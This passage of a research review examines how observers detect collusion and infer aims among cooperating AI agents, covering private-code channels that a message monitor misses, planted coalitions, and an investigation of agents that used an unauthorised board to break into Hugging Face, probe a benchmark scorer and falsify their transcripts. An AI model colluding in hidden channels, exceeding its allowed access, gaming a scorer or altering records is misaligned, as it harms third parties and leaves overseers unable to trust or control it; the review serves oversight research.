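| Private code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code agrees with stated intention | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
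| Code contradicts stated intention | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from different hours in the same ten markets. The gap is large whenever there is a code and close to zero otherwise. The monitor flagged the markets with only a code least often. Another monitor, which read only the messages of the seller who would send the code, found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. It had little chance of doing so, because that seller followed a script that produced the same distribution of messages with and without the code.

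The nine flags in the first row may not be false alarms. Nobody told those sellers to collude, but they openly discussed price floors, which a regulator might well call collusion.

A zero gap would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages, so Denamganaï also measured how much each listener's action depended on which message it received, regardless of wording. When a seller stated its intention, the outsider's score was 0.05 (interval 0.003 to 0.10), which is barely above zero. A second way of classifying the actions gave a clearer score of 0.14.

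Denamganaï stresses that the test detects a private channel, "not collusion as such". It can't detect the pairs with a joint bonus and neutral messages, even though they had a reason to collude. It also can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording, because rewording leaves the code intact. But two agents with a harmless private shorthand might well produce a large gap.

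The experiment was also an easy case. The partner had explicit instructions to follow the code, and neither agent knew about the test or tried to evade it. The results therefore don't show whether agents would invent a code themselves, or whether the test would detect one if they did.

Shared training can shrink the gap here, which is a different problem from the one it causes for text similarity. The outsider is a copy of the partner's model so that the two will react alike to ordinary messages. But if the convention comes from training instead of private instructions, the outsider will also respond to it. Denamganaï suggests adding a second outsider built on another company's model. If the gap is larger with that outsider, part of the convention probably comes from the shared weights.

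### Coordination without messages

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for signs of this in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

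If the target is 203 and all ten agents follow the same strategy, they alternate between choosing 20 each, which is too low, and 21 each, which is too high. To succeed, they have to choose different numbers, for instance with seven choosing 20 and three choosing 21.

Riedl asked whether the group as a whole contains information that its members don't contain individually. Let V be the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, and let X_k be agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One test calculates

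S = I(V now; V next) − Σ_k I(X_k now; V next)

If S is positive, the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. Duplicated information lowers S because the sum counts it once for each agent. If ten agents always move in lockstep and each one's guess carries the same one bit of information about the next error, S is 1 − 10 = −9.

A second test measures how much information about two agents' next guesses is available only from their current guesses taken together. In the earlier example, two robots' turns gave this kind of information about the third robot's turn, which depended on whether theirs matched.

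Both measures can be positive even without coordination, since all the agents use the same model and react to the same feedback. Riedl therefore compares the measures with their values on shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles. Another rearranges the guesses in time, which disrupts how the agents' moves line up. A further control uses simulated agents that each search for the target independently, halving the remaining range after every round. This control matters most because its agents react to the same feedback but do not coordinate.

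The main experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, such as an engineer with particular interests and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The first test was significant at the 5% level for only about 3.5% of groups, no more than chance would produce. The combined result for all groups was highly significant, so the test may provide some evidence about the groups in general, but very little about any one of them. The pair test was significant for about 32% of groups.

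The pair test also depends heavily on the control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the first two conditions passed and the third failed (p = 0.991). When the control was the simulated independent searchers, only the third passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this second comparison stricter and attributes the third condition's earlier failure to sparse data. That is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions is modest evidence.

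Sets of three agents provide stronger evidence for the third condition. In that condition, the three agents' current guesses jointly predicted the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but in the other two conditions they did not. The three guesses predicted the error no better than the best two of them did, so the agents seem to have coordinated by adjusting to the group's feedback, not through more complicated combinations.

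The three conditions had similar success rates, so better coordination did not clearly lead to better results. Across groups, neither shared information nor jointly held information predicted success by itself, but the two together did (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as a sign that groups need both a common direction and different roles. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept alternating between too high and too low.

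The designed graph in this game has no links between the agents, but each agent can affect all the others. If an observer forced one agent to guess 50 in every round, the others would hear "too high" more often and lower their guesses. An observer who looked only for messages would miss these links, and the information test would show signs of coordination but would not recover the graph.

The first test also requires the observer to choose V, which was easy for Riedl because the agents' task was known. An observer of an unfamiliar group could still use the pair test, which doesn't need V, but a positive result wouldn't show what the agents were coordinating to achieve.

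## Inferring the aims of cooperating AI agents

Researchers can most easily study the shared aim of a group of agents by choosing that aim themselves, hiding it from an observer, and then checking whether the observer can find it.

### Planting a coalition

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of language-model agents a cooperative task and told some of them to work for each other instead of the whole group. In one task, the agents share out tickets in a software project. Each agent is told its own skills and free hours, discusses the tickets with the others, and then claims at most one ticket. The group's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the effort the work takes and with duplicate claims. Because the score is explicit, an observer can calculate the best possible result and how far the group fell short of it.

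To plant a coalition, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and added a few lines to their prompts, telling them that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. They describe a coalition member as maximising

(1 − λ) · group's objective + λ · coalition's objective

where λ is 0 for an honest agent and 1 for an agent that ignores the group's task. The agents never calculate λ. It only describes how strongly the prompt pulls them away from the task.

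Nakamura and colleagues look for coalition play in agents' actions and messages. For actions, they measure each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the non-members minus the average regret of the members. If each member could have gained 1 more and each non-member 4 more, the advantage is 3. The language model GPT-5.4 scores the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. Two honest agents may end up with good tickets by luck, so the researchers compare both measures with their values in runs of the same tasks without a private channel.

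Collusion is direct if both measures rise, hidden if only the advantage rises, and attempted if only the conversation score rises.

The coalition advantage can be zero even for a very successful coalition. Suppose two members claim the easiest tickets and leave the hard ones to everyone else. If duplicate claims carry a heavy penalty, no agent can do better by switching alone. Every agent's regret is then zero, and so is the coalition advantage.

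### What the planted coalitions did

The experiment covered 19 language models. When the prompts told two agents to collude, the coalition advantage rose for 15 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point for 15. When the agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, the coalition advantage rose for 11 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point for two.

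Nakamura and colleagues call the second case unprompted collusion, but the evidence for it in the agents' actions is weak. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is close to the half expected by chance if the channel had no effect. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant rise when the researchers extended its test from ten random seeds to 50, but they had picked it because it stood out in the first test, and they treat the result as exploratory.

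The conversation score rose more reliably, by 0.51 on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71), but this may not be collusion either. On one of the scoring scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so two agents that use their channel to avoid claiming the same ticket could raise the score by being helpful. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

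Three people read and scored 36 transcripts as a check on the model's scores. The model's ranking agreed fairly well with the human ranking on whether collusion had occurred (correlation 0.67), but less well on whether agents had tried to tamper with others' decisions (0.37).

A second task, set in a hospital, shows that a group's overall result can be a poor guide to its members' aims. One agent controls the supplies that all the departments need. Coalitions that included this agent and were told to benefit themselves left the group's regret at 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest groups. Coalitions told to do damage, even at their own expense, raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30. But when the coalition contained only departments and used the model Kimi K2, the same instruction produced a regret of 0.07. An observer who saw only the overall result would probably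 take these saboteurs for an honest team, because they lacked the power to do the damage they intended.

Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the observer knows who is in the coalition. An observer of a real group would have to search for the coalition, and in a large group even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms, as it does for links.

### The Hugging Face attack as an inference problem

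In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

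Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had separate tasks and no joint score, so there was no cooperative optimum to compare the agents' behaviour with. The investigation also had no control group.

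The investigators did have an unusually rich record of over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators used agents built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to search them.

To find out who wrote a message, these analysis agents searched the transcripts for the action that posted it, because anyone could post on the board under any name and at least one agent impersonated another by accident. They also looked for the agents that had read the message. The investigators weren't sure at first that a name always referred to the same agent, but tracing messages to their writers made them more confident that it usually did.

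The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see the time, assuming that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 11:00 60 steps later, the method would put the 30th step at 10:30. They checked the estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and also hid known times and estimated them from the others. They describe the estimates as quite accurate in most cases, but the method can be badly wrong when one step takes much longer than the rest.

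Timing alone can't establish that one agent influenced another. One agent created a mailbox on the board where others could leave it messages, and about five hours later a second agent did the same. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the mailbox as a new idea, and Wijk and colleagues believe that it came up with the idea independently rather than copying the first. The agents' shared training makes this plausible. In a later case, an agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, which is much better evidence of a link.

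### How complete the record was

The investigators tested how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered by picking 100 messages at random, excluding files, and trying to trace each one to its writer. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely agent behind another six. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it because some are cut short or have gaps. A sample of 100 is too small to fix these percentages very precisely, but it is enough to show that the transcripts aren't missing a large share of the activity.

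An earlier version of this check found that many relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators sampled 15 messages about Hugging Face and could trace only three to these transcripts. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15 and estimated the overall share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Without the check, the investigators might have mistaken a minority's aims for those of the whole group.

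The agents also communicated outside the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the internal system where the agents had set it up. Wijk and colleagues say this fits what they saw, but that they didn't investigate it carefully. They also covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI has reported further break-ins after that date.

The investigators' dataset leaves out the agents that never used the board, which were most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. This may be the most important gap for questions about aims, because we can't tell from the data whether those agents had different aims or just never found the board.

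### Who joined and who gave orders

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. This makes influence hard to measure, because few agents stayed out to compare with those that joined.

The investigators could still identify coordinators from the assignments that agents sent each other. One early coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. It did little to direct the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents coordinated that attack, including the first one able to run its own code on the company's servers.

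An agent that receives an assignment might have done the same thing anyway, so an assignment is not necessarily an effective link. Only 25 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason. Many agents changed course after a general announcement that the break-in had worked. Replaying an agent's input without a particular message would have directly tested that message's influence, but the investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

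All 11 of the agents that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity on the board then fell sharply as the attack ended. The fall doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment.

### Two aims behind the same actions

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Could an observer have distinguished these two aims from the agents' actions alone?

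The attack alone would not have been enough to distinguish the two aims, because an agent with either aim would break into the same servers and download the same private datasets. For instance, a record of an earlier test run might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

The agents' earlier actions are more informative. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. This is good evidence against the simplest version of answer theft.

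But the agents could have passed by submitting that flag, and instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI wasn't using such a check. An observer who saw only the agents' actions, and assumed they knew there was no such check, might conclude that they didn't care about passing. Their messages and reasoning reveal the false belief that explains their behaviour. This is a practical case of the rationality objection, because the observer has to know what the agents believed before inferring what they wanted.

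An agent with the flag might still have wanted a legitimate solution that used the specified flaw. Many agents were confident that no such solution existed for their task, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The evidence for the agents' confidence is again mainly what they wrote.

The best evidence about the aim of the attack therefore comes from text. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and recorded every reason it could find:

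| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

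At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so the table hardly separates those reasons. The investigators' conclusion depends more on a second classification. In it, the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. The agents that joined in that hour may also have differed from those that started the attack.

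Nearly everything the agents wrote and did fits an attempt to pass the test. They could pass by using either information about the scorer or a stolen solution, and it is much less clear how far they preferred one route over the other.

### A shared aim or many similar ones

A general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped every agent whose task was impossible, so even selfish agents had a reason to work on it together. An agent that gave something up for the others would be better evidence of a shared aim. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own task, even though the results would be useful mainly to the rest of the group.

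How much this reveals depends on what the agents thought they had to lose. Let p be the agent's chance of passing if it doesn't run the experiment, on a scale where passing is worth 1. Let V be the value of the result to the other agents, and w the weight the agent gives to their success. If the experiment is certain to ruin its task, the agent should volunteer when

w · V > p

Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. Their p was close to zero, so even a tiny concern for the others would have been enough. Recruiters also used this argument. One told a reluctant agent that it had no score to lose and that its result would save hundreds.

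Other agents protected their own chances of success. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer prepared to run it, but called it off minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too great. The investigators also found that agents preferred work that would help with their own task, although the investigators noticed none that took from the group without contributing. All this suggests that the agents gave some weight to one another and considerable weight to themselves, rather than working as a team for a single common reward.

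### Records the agents could alter

The methods in earlier sections allow for noise and missing data, but not for agents that edit the record. The investigators found entries that agents had falsified in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These falsifications were all small tests and easy to recognise. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

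Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed more sophisticated falsification, designed to be harder to detect. They think this is unlikely because they would expect to have seen some cases between the simple tests and a perfect deception. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents would have improved their methods gradually and left the intermediate attempts in view. The search also missed a falsified entry by the agent that founded the board.

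The messages are open to similar doubt. By 19 July, agents had enough access to make editing or deleting them feasible, and OpenAI didn't copy them until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw them succeed. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check what happened that day.

Unlike decoy links, which can mislead an observer about which messages matter, a falsified entry misleads the observer about what an agent did. In this case, the agents wanted the scorer to believe they had solved their tasks honestly, so any falsification the investigators missed would probably make the agents look more honest than they were.

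### Analysts that made mistakes

The investigators read selected passages themselves but left most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. They say they had to defer substantially to these agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In both cases, the investigators expect there are other errors they didn't catch.

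Random errors would mostly add noise to the results, but the investigators also suspect a bias, because the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear in its account that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the submission sound too concerning. This bias could make the attackers' motives look better than they were, or their coordination look more impressive than it was.

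The analysts also had a kind of conflict of interest, because about 5% of the attackers ran on the same model they did, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident they would have detected them.

Having people classify a random sample of transcripts would have partly addressed this problem. The Colosseum study did this with 36 transcripts, which were enough to show which of the model's judgments were less reliable. The classification of motives had no comparable check, and it required the kind of fine distinction on which the Colosseum judge agreed less well with people.

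### Stated reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning might not reflect the motives behind its actions, even if the record is complete and the analysts make no mistakes. The investigators are appropriately cautious and refer only to "apparent reasoning" in their table.

The agents' written reasoning is worth taking seriously here, partly because they often wrote things that made them look bad. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Agents that wanted to falsify their actions seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but point out that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this text. An agent that has never gained or lost reward for what it writes there has less reason to make it look acceptable.

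But we can't treat the 97 agents that gave the same reason as independent witnesses, because they were mostly copies of one model and had been reading the same board, where other agents explained what the attack was for. An agent might have joined because everyone else was joining, then repeated the explanation it had just read. The investigators found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share.

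A replay could also test whether an agent's stated reason explains its action. If an observer removed every mention of the scorer from the agent's input and it still joined the attack, the stated reason would not be why it joined. Such tests matter because some agents in Colosseum planned in their messages to collude, then chose actions that didn't benefit the coalition.

### The aim of an episode and the objective from training

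An aim can belong to a single episode. The agents wanted to pass ExploitGym because OpenAI had given them ExploitGym tasks, and they wanted information about the scorer because they believed the scorer was an obstacle. A different task would have given them different aims. The objective that training instilled is whatever disposition the agents bring to every task, and it determines what they would do in situations outside this record.

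Several such objectives would explain the attack. Training might have produced agents that seek high scores by any available means, persist with whatever task they receive, or readily take on work from other agents. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Any of these dispositions could lead an agent with an impossible task to join the board and then the attack.

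A few actions slightly narrow the agents' possible aims. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it was malicious. Agents that cared only about their score would have had no obvious reason to veto the email or refuse to attack. But ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did.

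Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. All three questions were outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the main model.

Varying the task would help to identify an agent's aim. An agent that aims only for high scores should use the board less if nobody is scoring its work, while one that aims to help its peers should keep answering their requests. An agent that is merely persistent should ignore the board if its own task is easy. These comparisons require access to the model itself, and even the most detailed record of its behaviour on one benchmark can't replace them.
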